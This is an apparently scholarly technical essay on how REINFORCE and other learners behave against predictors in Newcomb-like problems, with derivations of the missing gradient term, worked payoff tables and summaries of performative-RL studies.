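Death in Damascus, another standard problem from decision theory, is a case of this. You can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death has already gone to the city where he predicts you will be. In the version that Bell and colleagues use, you get 10 if you avoid him and 0 if you don't. If p is the probability of staying, J = 20p(1 − p), which peaks at p = 1/2. Its slope is 20 − 40p, and the estimator averages half that, 10 − 20p. Although Death is a more hostile predictor than the one in Newcomb's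 problem, REINFORCE moves p in the right direction on average, because the payoff for staying when he expects you to flee equals the payoff for fleeing when he expects you to stay. In Newcomb's problem, the corresponding payoffs are 0 and 15.

For any other M, we can measure the estimator's error by splitting M into a symmetric part S = (M + Mᵀ)/2 and an antisymmetric part K = (M − Mᵀ)/2. Since πᵀKπ is zero for every π, J = πᵀSπ and the full gradient is 2Sπ. The estimator instead follows Mπ = Sπ + Kπ, which is half the full gradient plus an error, Kπ, that comes entirely from the part of M that has no effect on expected reward. In Newcomb's problem, half the full gradient is +2.5 per unit of p and the error is −7.5.

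The omission can also be harmless when the predictor is weak. Suppose each unit of p adds k to the chance of a full box. The missing term is then 10k, and the full gradient is 10k − 5. If k is below one half, the full gradient is negative too. The estimator overstates how steep the slope is, but two-boxing is the better policy and the learner moves towards it. With the original sums, the missing term outweighs the estimator's −1,000 once k exceeds 0.001. If the predictor samples a forecast from the policy's own probabilities and then reverses it with probability 1 − c, k is 2c − 1. The estimator therefore has the wrong sign whenever c is above 50.05 per cent, the same accuracy above which one-boxers earn more on average.

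### Why less noise doesn't help

The usual remedies for a poor gradient estimate are more samples, a baseline and a better critic. All three reduce noise, but the error here is a bias. At p = 0.5 in Newcomb's problem, the estimates for θ behave as follows:

| What multiplies the score | Average | Standard deviation of one draw |
|---|---|---|
| The reward | −1.25 | 4.5 |
| The reward minus a baseline of 7.5 | −1.25 | 2.5 |
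| The exact advantage | −1.25 | 0 |

Larger batches make the learner more likely to move θ in the wrong direction. With the raw reward and a single draw, the learner lowers θ half the time, raises it a quarter of the time and otherwise leaves it unchanged. With 100 draws per update, the standard deviation of the average falls to 0.45, and the chance of a step in the right direction is about 3 in 1,000.

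A baseline still leaves the average unchanged when there is a predictor, but that average is now only the partial gradient.

In the last row of the table, a perfect critic assigns values of 5 to one-boxing and 10 to two-boxing at p = 0.5. The advantages are −2.5 and +2.5 and the scores are 0.5 and −0.5, so every draw gives a gradient estimate of −1.25. The critic's values are correct at p = 0.5. At p = 0.6 they would be 6 and 11, but the update leaves out that change. Bell and colleagues found a similar limit for value-based learners. They proved that such a learner, even if its values become accurate, can settle only on a policy whose actions are all best given that policy, which in Newcomb's problem means always two-boxing.

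### The extra terms over many steps

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the policy gradient theorem as replacing a problem in sensitivity analysis (how does the system change with θ?) with a simpler one about averages. When the environment reads θ, part of the sensitivity analysis comes back. To find that part, let rewards and transitions carry a subscript θ in the equation for Q:

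Q(s, a) = R_θ(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P_θ(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Its gradient has three parts:

∇Q(s, a) = ∇R_θ(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ V(s′) ∇P_θ(s′ | s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P_θ(s′ | s, a) ∇V(s′)

Sutton and colleagues' proof keeps only the part with ∇V(s′), which passes the calculation on to the next state. The other two parts now enter at every step and accumulate as the recursion unrolls. With the log-derivative identity applied to both π_θ and P_θ, the result is

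∇J(θ) = E[Σ_t γ^t (Q(s_t, a_t) ∇log π_θ(a_t | s_t) + ∇R_θ(s_t, a_t) + γV(s_{t+1}) ∇log P_θ(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t))]

The part with Q is the ordinary policy gradient. The missing term is the gradient of the reward plus the discounted value of the next state times the gradient of that state's log-probability. If the predictor also influences where the agent starts, the missing term includes V(s_0) ∇log ρ_θ(s_0) as well.

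Suppose a car drives carefully with probability p on a road where other drivers know its habits, and another driver cuts in with probability 0.2 + 0.3p, whatever the car does on this occasion. The next state is worth 4 if the driver cuts in and 10 if not, and γ is 0.9. The probability of the worse state rises by 0.3 per unit of p, so the transition part of the missing term is 0.9 × 0.3 × (4 − 10) = −1.62 per unit of p. If careful driving has a Q-value 1 higher than aggressive driving, the estimator averages +1 for this step, but the correct figure is −0.62.

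Only the difference between the next states' values matters in this calculation. Adding 100 to both values would change nothing, because the score of the next state averages zero given the state and action. If all possible next states had the same value, the transition part would be zero, however strongly the environment responded to θ.

Basu and colleagues derive a gradient with the same three kinds of term, but their printed theorem contains an error. It multiplies ∇log P_θ(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) by the advantage A(s_t, a_t), which doesn't depend on the next state. That product averages to zero by the zero-average property, so the formula would omit the effect of transitions. Their lemma comparing the values of two policies correctly multiplies the change in transition probabilities by γ and the value of the next state. Their performative policy gradient algorithm estimates the advantage from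 the observed return, which varies with the next state, so the effect of transitions needn't vanish in practice.

They also bound how much the environment's response can matter when the best policy replaces the current one. Relative to the sensitivity of rewards to the policy, the bound weights the sensitivity of transitions by γ/(1 − γ) times the largest possible reward. At γ = 0.99, γ/(1 − γ) is 99. A small change in where the agent goes next can affect everything it earns afterwards, so the missing term can be large in long tasks even if the environment responds only slightly to θ.

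### A predictor with a threshold

All of these formulas assume that the predictor's response changes smoothly with θ. The earlier predictor that fills the box only if p is above one half breaks this assumption. Against that predictor,

J = 5 − 5p for p up to 0.5, and J = 15 − 5p for p above 0.5

Expected reward jumps from 2.5 to almost 12.5 as p passes one half. On either side of the jump, a small change in p doesn't affect the box, so the missing term is zero and the full derivative is −5 per unit of p. The score-function estimator also averages −5, so it is an unbiased estimate of the full gradient at every p except 0.5, where the derivative doesn't exist. It still leads the learner the wrong way, because a derivative describes only small changes around the current policy and so misses the 10-point jump. At p = 0.55, expected reward is 12.25. A step that lowers p to 0.45 cuts it to 2.75,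 where the exact gradient still points toward lower p.

The published results exclude this case by assumption. Schulman and colleagues' rule for computation graphs requires every random quantity that depends directly on θ to have a differentiable probability. Chen and Huang assume that rewards and transitions change smoothly with the policy, which ensures the full gradient exists.

The partial gradient needs no such condition, because it holds the environment fixed. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* uses this to prove that a simple learning rule, which steadily favours actions with higher values, approaches what it calls local stability however abruptly the environment responds. A single policy is locally stable when the partial gradient offers no further improvement. In the threshold problem, always two-boxing is locally stable, but its expected reward is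 only 5.

Real predictors may be less sharp. Bell and colleagues note that a predictor that estimates p from samples responds continuously. This restores the full gradient but doesn't necessarily make it useful. Suppose the chance of a full box is 1/(1 + e^(−100(p − 0.5))), which rises from under 1 per cent at p = 0.45 to over 99 per cent at p = 0.55. At p = 0.5 the missing term is +250 per unit of p, compared with the estimator's −5. At p = 0.6 the missing term is below 0.05. The full gradient is positive only between about p = 0.447 and p = 0.553, and a learner that follows the full gradient from inside that band will reach an expected reward of about 12.2. From p = 0.3, the same learner would lower p, as REINFORCE does.

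## Where the learner ends up

In Newcomb's problem, each update lowers the probability of one-boxing on average. To see where this leads, suppose the learner takes many small steps, or averages each step over a large batch, so that θ moves almost smoothly. It then follows

dθ/dt = −5p(1 − p)

One unit of time is 1/α updates, or 2.5 updates at a step size of 0.4. The right-hand side is negative for every p strictly between 0 and 1, so p falls towards 0 and expected reward falls towards 5, the lowest value for any policy in this problem.

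### How long one-boxing can last

The update is zero at both p = 0 and p = 1, so a learner certain to one-box would stay that way. But the rest point at p = 1 is unstable. If ε is the probability of two-boxing, then dε/dt ≈ 5ε² near p = 1, so any positive ε grows, though very slowly while it is small. Starting from θ₀, the learner reaches p = 1/2 at time (2θ₀ + e^θ₀ − e^(−θ₀))/5.

| Starting p | Time to reach p = 0.5 | Updates at α = 0.4 |
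|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 22 | 54 |
| 0.999 | 203 | 506 |
| 0.9999 | 2,003 | 5,009 |

Each extra nine in the starting probability of one-boxing makes the wait about ten times longer. After 100 updates, a learner that began at 0.999 is still at about 0.9988, and someone who checked it then could easily conclude that it had settled on one-boxing.

With one draw per update and raw rewards, an individual run can look even more settled. At p = 0.999 and α = 0.4, one-boxing with a full box raises θ by 0.004. Two-boxing with a full box lowers θ by about 6, which takes p to 0.71 in one step. But the learner two-boxes only once in 1,000 draws at first, and less often as θ rises. About half of such learners would make more than 3,700 draws before first two-boxing. A baseline close to 10 nearly stops this rise and cuts the median to about 690 draws.

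Practitioners often add an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for being random. With weight λ, the bonus changes the update to −(5 + λθ)p(1 − p), so the learner settles at θ = −5/λ. At λ = 1, it then one-boxes about 0.7 per cent of the time. The bonus also makes the learner move away from near-certain one-boxing faster.

### A predictor that lags behind

Other drivers may know how a car behaved last month but not how it has behaved since this morning's software update. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem likewise reads an old version of the policy, which one-boxed with probability q. The reward for two-boxing is 5 higher whatever q is, so the average update is still −5p(1 − p), and the learner still ends up two-boxing.

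When the predictor lags behind the policy, the rewards look different along the way. Suppose p and q are both 0.6, so expected reward is 8. The learner moves to p = 0.5 while the predictor still uses 0.6, and expected reward rises to 8.5. Once the predictor catches up, it falls to 7.5. Each update therefore seems to work at first, and the later decline is easy to blame on something else. The estimator is unbiased for the gradient of today's expected reward, because today's θ has no effect on today's box.

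Basu and colleagues give an example with this kind of delay, in which a bank approves or refuses loans. In each period, the average credit score of applicants moves a fraction β of the way towards a level that depends on the bank's approval rate. A bank that optimises against the current scores ends up with lower average utility than one that allows for the shift.

The lag matters more when the better action depends on the forecast. In Death in Damascus, staying earns 10(1 − q) and fleeing earns 10q, where q is the forecast probability of staying. Because the forecast lags behind the policy, the learner responds to where Death expected it to be some time ago, and it can overshoot the even mix.

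### Ratifiable and performatively stable policies

Bell and colleagues describe the possible end points with an idea from decision theory. A policy is strongly ratifiable if every action it takes with positive probability has the highest expected return of all the available actions, given how the environment responds to that very policy. It is weakly ratifiable if the actions it takes all have the same expected return, even if some action it never takes would do better. Every deterministic policy is weakly ratifiable in this sense, since it takes only one action in each state. (Whether a rational agent ought to choose ratifiable policies is a separate question, which belongs with the dispute over decision theories.)

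| Problem | Strongly ratifiable policies | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Always two-box | Always one-box |
| Death in Damascus | Stay with probability 1/2 | The same |
| Coordination game | Always a; always b; a with probability 1/3 | Always a |

In the coordination game, the other player draws an action from the agent's policy. Each player gets 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing if they differ. The policy that chooses a with probability 1/3 is ratifiable, although its expected reward of 2/3 is the lowest of any policy.

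These definitions also explain why one-boxing is a rest point. Take a softmax policy, which has one parameter for each action and makes the action's probability proportional to e^θ_a. In a problem with one state, REINFORCE changes θ_a on average in proportion to

π(a) (Q(a) − V)

where Q(a) is the action's expected reward and V is the policy's. This is zero for every action exactly when each action is either never taken or earns V, which is the definition of weak ratifiability. A deterministic policy that leaves out a better action is therefore a rest point, but an unstable one, because the learner reinforces the better action as soon as it has any probability at all.

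*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) adapted the closely related idea of performative stability, along with performative optimality, from supervised learning. For a single decision, a policy is performatively stable exactly when it is strongly ratifiable. Over many steps, a policy that is strongly ratifiable in every state is performatively stable, but a performatively stable policy may act badly in states it never reaches.

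Stability and optimality place different conditions on the derivatives of J(θ, φ), where θ and φ are the two copies of the parameters. A performatively stable policy maximises J over θ with φ held fixed at the policy's own parameters. If that maximum lies at a finite θ, then ∇₁J = 0 there. A performatively optimal policy must satisfy ∇₁J + ∇₂J = 0. The score-function estimator's expected value is ∇₁J, so a learner that comes to rest does so where ∇₁J = 0. The full gradient there equals the missing term, ∇₂J, and nothing in the learning process makes that term zero.

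Mandal and colleagues illustrate the difference with one state and two actions. If the policy takes action a with probability x, action a gives a reward of 1/2 − cx and action b gives 1/2 + cx, where c is a small positive number. Always taking b is performatively stable and gives a reward of 1/2. The best policy has x = 1/4 and an expected reward of 1/2 + c/8. A policy-gradient learner that starts at x = 1/2 has an expected reward of 1/2. Its expected reward rises until x falls to 1/4, but the learner keeps lowering x and loses the whole gain as x approaches 0.

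The loss can be much larger than that. In one of Bell and colleagues' examples, the first action has a reward of 1 and the second has a reward of 0, but both rewards are reduced by 100(x − 1/2)², where x is the probability of the first action. The best policy has x = 0.505 and an expected reward of about 0.5. It isn't even weakly ratifiable, because it mixes two actions with different rewards. The partial gradient depends only on the difference of 1 between the actions, so a learner that follows it moves to x = 1, where its reward is −24.

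Basu and colleagues split a policy's shortfall from the optimum into two parts. The first is what the optimal policy would gain or lose in the current environment, and the second is what it would gain from the environment's response to it. For always two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, the first part is −5, because a one-boxer who faces an empty box gets nothing, and the second is +10, because the box becomes full. The total shortfall is 5, but the partial gradient omits the second part entirely.

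Mandal and colleagues also prove that two kinds of retraining converge to a performatively stable policy. In one, the learner repeatedly finds the best policy for the current environment and deploys it. In the other, it takes a single gradient step between deployments. Both proofs assume that the environment responds smoothly and that a quadratic penalty, with weight λ, discourages the learner from concentrating on a few actions. In Newcomb's problem, the penalised stable policy has p = 1/2 − 5/(2λ). Their condition for full retraining requires λ above 240 here, which puts p at about 0.49. A penalty this strong makes the policy almost random, but p is still below one half.

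### What value-based learners do

Bell and colleagues' theorem on where a learner can settle covers value-based methods but not policy gradients. It assumes that the learner becomes greedy, in the limit taking only the actions it values most, and that if its policy converges, its value estimates converge to the true values for that policy. Under these conditions, the learner can converge only to a policy that is strongly ratifiable in the states it keeps visiting. If the estimates become accurate only for the actions it keeps trying, the theorem guarantees only weak ratifiability. A learner that stops exploring can therefore keep one-boxing, because it no longer finds out what two-boxing would pay.

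They also proved that a strongly ratifiable policy always exists if the environment responds continuously, but a learner may be unable to reach one. In Death in Damascus, the only strongly ratifiable policy is an even mix of the two cities. An ε-greedy learner can never settle on that mix because it takes its favourite action except when it occasionally explores at random. Instead, it keeps changing its favourite city, and Death is nearly always in whichever city is the current favourite. As exploration fades, the learner's expected reward approaches 0, compared with 5 for the even mix.

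A softmax learner can mix, because it gives each action a probability that rises smoothly with its estimated value. Bell and colleagues constructed a three-action problem, the Repellor Problem, in which this doesn't help. Each action pays more when the policy often takes the next action in a fixed cycle. Close to uniform play, each action also pays more the more often the policy takes it. Uniform play is the only strongly ratifiable policy, but any small imbalance reinforces itself. They proved that a class of learners that includes slowly cooling softmax learners almost surely never converges there. ("Cooling" means gradually lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choices are.)

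Their experiments tested softmax learners on two further problems. The first was an asymmetric Death in Damascus, in which meeting Death in Aleppo pays 5 instead of 0. The only ratifiable policy is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3, which is also optimal. The temperature at step n was n^(−a), so a larger a means faster cooling. Each learner ran for 5,000 steps, with 20,000 learners for every a on a grid spaced at 0.025 and 510,000 for every a on a finer grid between 0.5 and 0.55, where the success rate had a kink. Learners reliably found this policy if the cooling was slow enough. The payoff matrix is symmetric, so a policy gradient would also point in the right direction on average.

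The second problem was loss-averse rock-paper-scissors. The opponent samples its action from the agent's own policy, and the agent's reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. In five softmax runs, the probability of playing rock didn't settle. Five ε-greedy runs swung between actions over longer and longer periods. Bell and colleagues conjecture, but haven't proved, that neither kind of learner converges in this game. Failing to converge may not be a loss here, because the only ratifiable policy is uniform play, which has an expected reward of −3, the worst of any policy. Always playing rock gives a reward of 0, since the opponent then always plays rock too.

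### An update that climbs nothing

Ordinary rock-paper-scissors shows why a policy-gradient learner may fail to settle. Let a win pay 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and let the predictor again play the agent's own mixture. The two sides play identically, so expected reward is zero for every policy and the full gradient is zero everywhere. With probabilities r for rock, h for paper and s for scissors, the actions' expected rewards are

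Q(rock) = s − h, Q(paper) = r − s, Q(scissors) = h − r

When r = 0.5 and h = s = 0.25, the expected rewards are 0 for rock, 0.25 for paper and −0.25 for scissors. Since V is zero, the average update of each softmax parameter is the action's probability times its expected reward, which gives 0, 0.0625 and −0.0625. The learner moves from scissors towards paper, which beats the rock that the learner overplays. The predictor then plays more paper too, so scissors becomes attractive, then rock, and the cycle continues.

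In Newcomb's problem, the learner does at least climb something. With the box held fixed, −5p is the part of the reward that depends on the learner's own choice, and the average update is its derivative with respect to θ. With a single parameter, any smooth update is the derivative of some function. With three, that needn't be so. If an update is the gradient of a function F(θ), then its Jacobian, the table of derivatives of each component with respect to each parameter, must be symmetric, because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. At uniform play, the Jacobian here is

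| | θ_rock | θ_paper | θ_scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update of θ_rock | 0 | −1/9 | 1/9 |
| Update of θ_paper | 1/9 | 0 | −1/9 |
| Update of θ_scissors | −1/9 | 1/9 | 0 |

This table is antisymmetric, because swapping its rows and columns reverses every sign. So the expected update is not the gradient of expected reward or of any other function, and the learner does not steadily improve any objective.

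The Jacobian is antisymmetric, with non-zero eigenvalues ±i√3/9, so a learner that starts near uniform play circles around it about once every 33 time units. Finite steps widen the circle because each step follows a tangent. At α = 0.4, one turn takes about 82 updates and increases the distance from uniform play by about 27 per cent. In the loss-averse version, the eigenvalues have positive real parts, so a learner following the average update spirals outward even with tiny steps.

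The antisymmetric part K of the payoff matrix causes both this rotation and the error in Newcomb's problem. K can push the learner in circles when there are three actions, but with two it can only push the learner one way or the other along a line, because a single probability determines the policy.

The same update arises when two identical copies of a learner train against each other and each treats the other as fixed. Holeček and Lisý (2026), in *NashDreamer*, note that such dynamics cycle both in simple matrix games and in sequential games with hidden information. The usual remedy is to penalise movement away from a reference policy. Holeček and Lisý chose a method of this kind over REINFORCE, which they considered too sensitive to its settings. In rock-paper-scissors, an entropy bonus has a similar effect because it pulls the policy towards uniform play. This helps in the ordinary game,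 but in the loss-averse game a strong enough bonus would hold the learner at the worst policy.

### Mixtures of policies

If a learner never settles on one policy, the series of policies it passes through may still be stable as a whole, even if no single policy in it is. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* treats such a series as a mixture from which the agent draws a policy for each episode.

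Suppose Death goes to whichever city you are more likely to be in, and to Damascus if the odds are even. No single policy is performatively stable, because going to the city Death doesn't choose would always be better. Now suppose you use two policies equally often, one that stays with probability 0.5 and one that stays with probability 0.49. Death goes to Damascus for the first and to Aleppo for the second. Averaged over the two cases, always staying and always fleeing would each earn 5, while the mixture earns 4.95, so no fixed alternative can gain more than 0.05. Moving 0.49 closer to 0.5 makes this gain as small as you like.

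The paper defines two gaps for a mixture. The global gap is the largest average gain that one alternative policy could make in the environments that the mixture brings about. It ignores how the environment would respond to the alternative policy, so it measures stability and doesn't measure optimality. The local gap adds up the gains from choosing different actions in each state, with later behaviour unchanged, weighted by how often the deployed policies visit that state. For a single policy, a local gap of zero is equivalent to stationarity, meaning no small change in the action probabilities improves the return while the environment stays fixed.

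Stationarity in the probabilities is a stricter condition than stationarity in the softmax parameters. Always one-boxing does not meet it, because moving a little probability to two-boxing gains 5 per unit of probability moved. The average softmax update there is zero only because the factor p(1 − p) is zero.

Hedge is the paper's learning rule for approaching local stability. After each deployment, the learner multiplies every action's probability by e^(ηwQ) and rescales, where η is a step size, w is how often the policy visits the state, and Q is the action's value. For rewards between 0 and 1, the local gap of the T policies taken together is at most

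(1/(1 − γ)²) √(S ln A / (2T))

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. The bound doesn't cover REINFORCE, whose average softmax update contains an extra factor of π(a). In Newcomb's problem, the missing factor makes Hedge give up one-boxing sooner. Its θ falls at a steady rate of 5 per unit of time, so it gets from p = 0.999 to even odds in 1.4 units, compared with 203.

Local stability can hide a large possible gain when success depends on several choices together. The paper shows this with a chain of stages that the agent must survive to earn anything. Suppose there are two stages with two actions at each. In environment A the first action is safe and the second is fatal, and in environment B the reverse holds. The environment is always the one in which the deployed policy does worse. A mixture of nearly uniform policies can encounter A and B equally often, and it survives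 with probability about 1/4. Always choosing the first action at one stage raises survival to 1/2 in A and cuts it to 0 in B, so the average stays at 1/4 and the local gap is zero. If the agent always chooses the first action at both stages, it always survives in A and always dies in B, so average survival rises to 1/2.

The paper proves that no mixture can close the global gap in this example. The two gaps are the same when there is only one decision, as in Newcomb's problem and rock-paper-scissors.

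For longer tasks, a version of Hedge without the visit weights approaches global stability to within a gap of at most γε_P/(1 − γ)³, provided the transition probabilities always stay within ε_P of some fixed reference. This guarantee is weak when the discount factor γ is close to 1. At γ = 0.9 and ε_P = 0.01, the bound is 9, while the highest possible return is 10.

### Experiments with policy-gradient agents

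Few studies have directly tested policy-gradient learners against predictors of this sort. The closest test is in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, where Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues built environments that run a copy of the agent to determine what it would do in situations it isn't in.

In one of these environments, Tempting Button, the agent sees a button with probability 0.25 on each turn. Pushing it gives a reward of 1, and leaving it alone gives −1. When there is no button, the agent's action has no effect. Instead, the environment runs the copy as if there were a button, and gives a reward of −1 if the copy pushes it and 1 if it doesn't. Always pushing gives an average reward of −0.5 per turn, and never pushing gives 0.5.

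The problem has the same structure as Newcomb's. If the agent and its copy push with probability b, expected reward per turn is

0.25(2b − 1) + 0.75(1 − 2b) = 0.5 − b

The first term, which the agent can affect through its actions, rises by 0.5 per unit of b. The second falls by 1.5 per unit of b, but the score-function estimator leaves out this decrease. A policy-gradient learner should therefore learn to push every button.

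Alexander and colleagues ran four standard algorithms for 100,000 steps, with five random seeds each. These included A2C, which is an actor-critic method, Q-learning, which is value-based, and DQN, which is Q-learning with a neural network.

| Algorithm | Type | Average reward per turn |
|---|---|---|
| A2C | Policy gradient | −0.498 |
| PPO | Policy gradient | −0.242 |
| Q-learning | Value-based | −0.449 |
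| DQN | Value-based | −0.467 |

All four scored below 0, which is what an agent that pushes at random would earn. A2C's score is almost exactly that of an agent that always pushes, and PPO's corresponds to pushing about 74 per cent of the time. Because the scores are averages, we can't tell from them whether PPO was still on its way to always pushing or had stopped short of it.

Their other experiments involve predictors that read more than the current policy. In one, the agent balances a pole on a cart (the standard CartPole task) and also makes a second choice on every step. The environment trains a copy of the agent on the same history with every reward set to zero, and penalises the agent if its second choice differs from the copy's. In another, the copy has half the agent's learning rate. The penalty therefore depends on how the agent learns as well as on its present θ, which the formulas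 for the partial gradient don't cover. Both PPO and DQN did significantly better over 10,000 episodes with a modification that makes the agent repeat one fixed action whenever its recorded history contains an action it wouldn't have taken. The modification never changes what the agent does in reality, but it simplifies the copy's behaviour and so makes the penalties easier to predict.

Two other experiments explicitly study Newcomb's problem, but neither tests a policy-gradient learner against a predictor that reads its policy. In *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016) trained a value-based learner on a version in which a robot decides whether to repair an oil leak. The learner learned the equivalent of one-boxing when the forecast was right more than about 75 per cent of the time. The forecast predicts the action itself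 with fixed accuracy, so an ordinary MDP can represent the problem.

The predictor in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* reads the policy. The opaque box holds 10 or nothing and the transparent one holds 1, so one-boxing is optimal if the predictor's accuracy is above 0.55. The agent one-boxed whenever that was optimal, but it already had the payoffs and the accuracy, and it compared whole policies on a grid without learning anything. A score-function learner on the same payoffs would have an average update of −p(1 − p) whatever the predictor's accuracy, so it would drift towards two-boxing even against a perfect predictor.

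## Predictors that read the sampled action, and predictors that draw their own sample

Two predictors can give every policy the same expected reward but push a policy-gradient learner in opposite directions. An action-reading predictor fills the box if the action the agent samples is one-boxing, which it can compute in advance if, for example, it has the agent's random seed. A sampling predictor draws its own separate action from the policy and fills the box if that action is one-boxing.

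Against the action-reading predictor, one-boxing always pays 10 and two-boxing always pays 5, so J = 10p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 5p. Against the sampling predictor, the two draws are independent and can combine in four ways:

J = p² · 10 + p(1 − p) · 0 + (1 − p)p · 15 + (1 − p)² · 5 = 5 + 5p

At p = 0.5, one-boxing has a score of 0.5 and two-boxing has a score of −0.5. This table lists every outcome and its probability against each predictor:

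| Action | Box | Reward | Reward × score | Probability, action-reading | Probability, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | Full | 10 | 5 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| One-box | Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Two-box | Full | 15 | −7.5 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Two-box | Empty | 5 | −2.5 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Average reward | | | | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Average reward × score | | | | +1.25 | −1.25 |

Each row has the same reward and score for both predictors, and only its probability differs. With the action-reading predictor, an agent that one-boxes never gets 0, and one that two-boxes never gets 15. For any p, the estimator averages 5p(1 − p) against the action-reading predictor and −5p(1 − p) against the sampling one. These averages correspond to +5 and −5 per unit of p.

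### When the prediction depends on the action

For the action-reading predictor, the probability of a full box is 1 given one-boxing and 0 given two-boxing. Neither probability depends on θ, so the missing term is zero and the estimator is unbiased. The problem is an ordinary decision process with two actions worth 10 and 5. The predictor fills the box before the agent chooses, but this doesn't affect the estimator, which uses only the rewards that accompany each action. Those rewards would be the same if the predictor filled the box afterwards.

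Now let the action-reading predictor make mistakes, and let q be the probability that it is right, whichever action the agent draws. One-boxing then pays 10q on average, and two-boxing pays 5q + 15(1 − q), or 15 − 10q. The gradient per unit of p is the difference,

20q − 15

which is positive only if q is above 0.75. A learner facing a predictor that is right 70 per cent of the time will learn to two-box, and it should, because two-boxing pays 8 and one-boxing pays 7. Meyer and colleagues' value-based robot switched at about the same accuracy.

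A sampling predictor that reverses its forecast with probability 1 − q gives the same expected reward, 15 − 10q + (20q − 15)p. But the estimator's gradient with respect to p still averages −5, so when q is above 0.75 the learner lowers p even though raising it would increase the expected reward.

With the payoffs from *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, REINFORCE's average gradient with respect to p would be 20q − 11 against an action-reading predictor with accuracy q. The gradient changes sign at q = 0.55, where the optimal policy also changes, so REINFORCE would move the policy in the right direction on either side of that threshold.

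A predictor can also read the sampled action with probability m and otherwise draw its own sample. Expected reward is still 5 + 5p, but the estimator's mean is 10m − 5, so the learner moves towards one-boxing on average only if the predictor reads the action more than half the time.

Bell and colleagues chose a predictor that knows only the action probabilities. They consider this more realistic for AI, since a program can at least act pseudo-randomly.

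### The simulated choice as a second decision

With a sampling predictor, the agent can compute the missing term from its own network. The box is full exactly when the simulated action, b, is one-boxing, so the score of a full box is just the score of one-boxing under the agent's own policy. If a is the agent's real action, the full gradient is

∇J = E[R(a, b) (∇log π_θ(a) + ∇log π_θ(b))]

At p = 0.5, the four equally likely cases are now:

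| Real action | Simulated action | Reward | Sum of the two scores | Reward × sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | One-box | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| One-box | Two-box | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-box | One-box | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-box | Two-box | 5 | −1 | −5 |
| Average | | 7.5 | 0 | 1.25 |

The average is 1.25, the true slope of J at θ = 0. When the two draws disagree, their scores cancel, so the reward of 15 has no effect. The average therefore depends only on the rewards of 10 and 5, as with the action-reading predictor. The sum of the scores averages zero, so subtracting a baseline still leaves the average estimate unchanged. Subtracting 7.5 from each reward cuts the standard deviation of a single estimate from about 5.4 to 1.25.

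This formula is the many-step form of REINFORCE applied to a trajectory with two decisions. The agent first answers the predictor's query with b, then reaches the real boxes and chooses a. In this trajectory, θ affects the box only through b, so the premise of parameter-free dynamics holds again. Whether the premise fails can therefore depend on what counts as the agent's actions. A learner whose training record includes the predictor's query and its own answer can estimate the full gradient without new theory.

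An actor-critic method may still lose the missing term, even when the query is in the record. Suppose the critic receives only the agent's observation, which is the same at the query and at the real choice. With no discounting, the one-step temporal-difference (TD) error after the query is 0 + V − V = 0, whichever answer the agent gave. The simulated action therefore adds nothing to the update, which is again −5 per unit of p. REINFORCE avoids this because it multiplies both scores by the eventual reward. An actor-critic method also avoids it if it sums the TD errors to the end of the trajectory without down-weighting later ones.

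The same method works for a predictor that runs the policy several times, with one extra score for each run. Suppose it runs the policy three times and fills the box if at least two of the draws are one-boxing. The chance of a full box is 3p² − 2p³, and so

J = 5 − 5p + 30p² − 20p³

The slope per unit of p is 60p(1 − p) − 5, which is positive only between about p = 0.09 and p = 0.91. The best policy one-boxes about 91 per cent of the time and earns about 10.2, slightly more than the 10 from always one-boxing. The occasional two-boxing earns the agent an extra 5 and usually doesn't change the predictor's majority vote. But a learner that starts below p = 0.09 and follows the full gradient ends up always two-boxing.

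### Choosing without remembering

An agent that can't tell a simulation from the real choice can't remember whether it has already chosen. Game theorists call this imperfect recall. They group the decision points that a player can't tell apart into an information set, and the player must use the same action probabilities at every point in the set. If the agent could tell the simulation from the real choice, it would one-box in the simulation, two-box in the real choice, and receive 15.

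Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, list simulation among the reasons why an AI system might have imperfect recall. They prove a lemma about the derivative of expected reward with respect to the probability of an action at an information set. In such a problem, this derivative equals the expected number of visits to that set, multiplied by the expected reward from taking the action on the present visit while following the current policy on all the others. The agent doesn't know which visit this is, so that expected reward is an average over the possible visits, each weighted by how often it occurs.

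With a sampling predictor there are always two visits, so the agent gives each a probability of one half.

| Present visit | One-box now | Two-box now | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The simulation | 15 − 5p | 5 − 5p | +10 |
| The real boxes | 10p | 5 + 10p | −5 |
| Average of the two | 7.5 + 2.5p | 5 + 2.5p | +2.5 |

Multiplying 2.5 by two visits gives 5, the slope of J with respect to p. When its record contains only the real choice, REINFORCE averages −5 and omits the +10 term. It then updates as an agent would if it were certain of being at the real boxes.

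The reasoning in this table is causal, since it changes one choice and holds the other fixed, yet it favours one-boxing. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, reaches the same conclusion about people. He argues that a predictor could be almost perfect only by simulating a person's thoughts in detail. On the view of consciousness he assumes, the simulation would be conscious too, so a participant couldn't tell whether they were the real person or the simulation. One-boxing gains the real person $1,000,000 if the participant is the simulation, and loses $1,000 if not. Neal also finds that choosing at random may be best if the predictor combines several unreliable simulations, as in the example with three runs. If a simulation had no experiences, he would recommend taking both boxes, because the participant would know they weren't the simulation. But the gradient doesn't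 depend on whether the simulation is conscious, since the same θ determines both draws.

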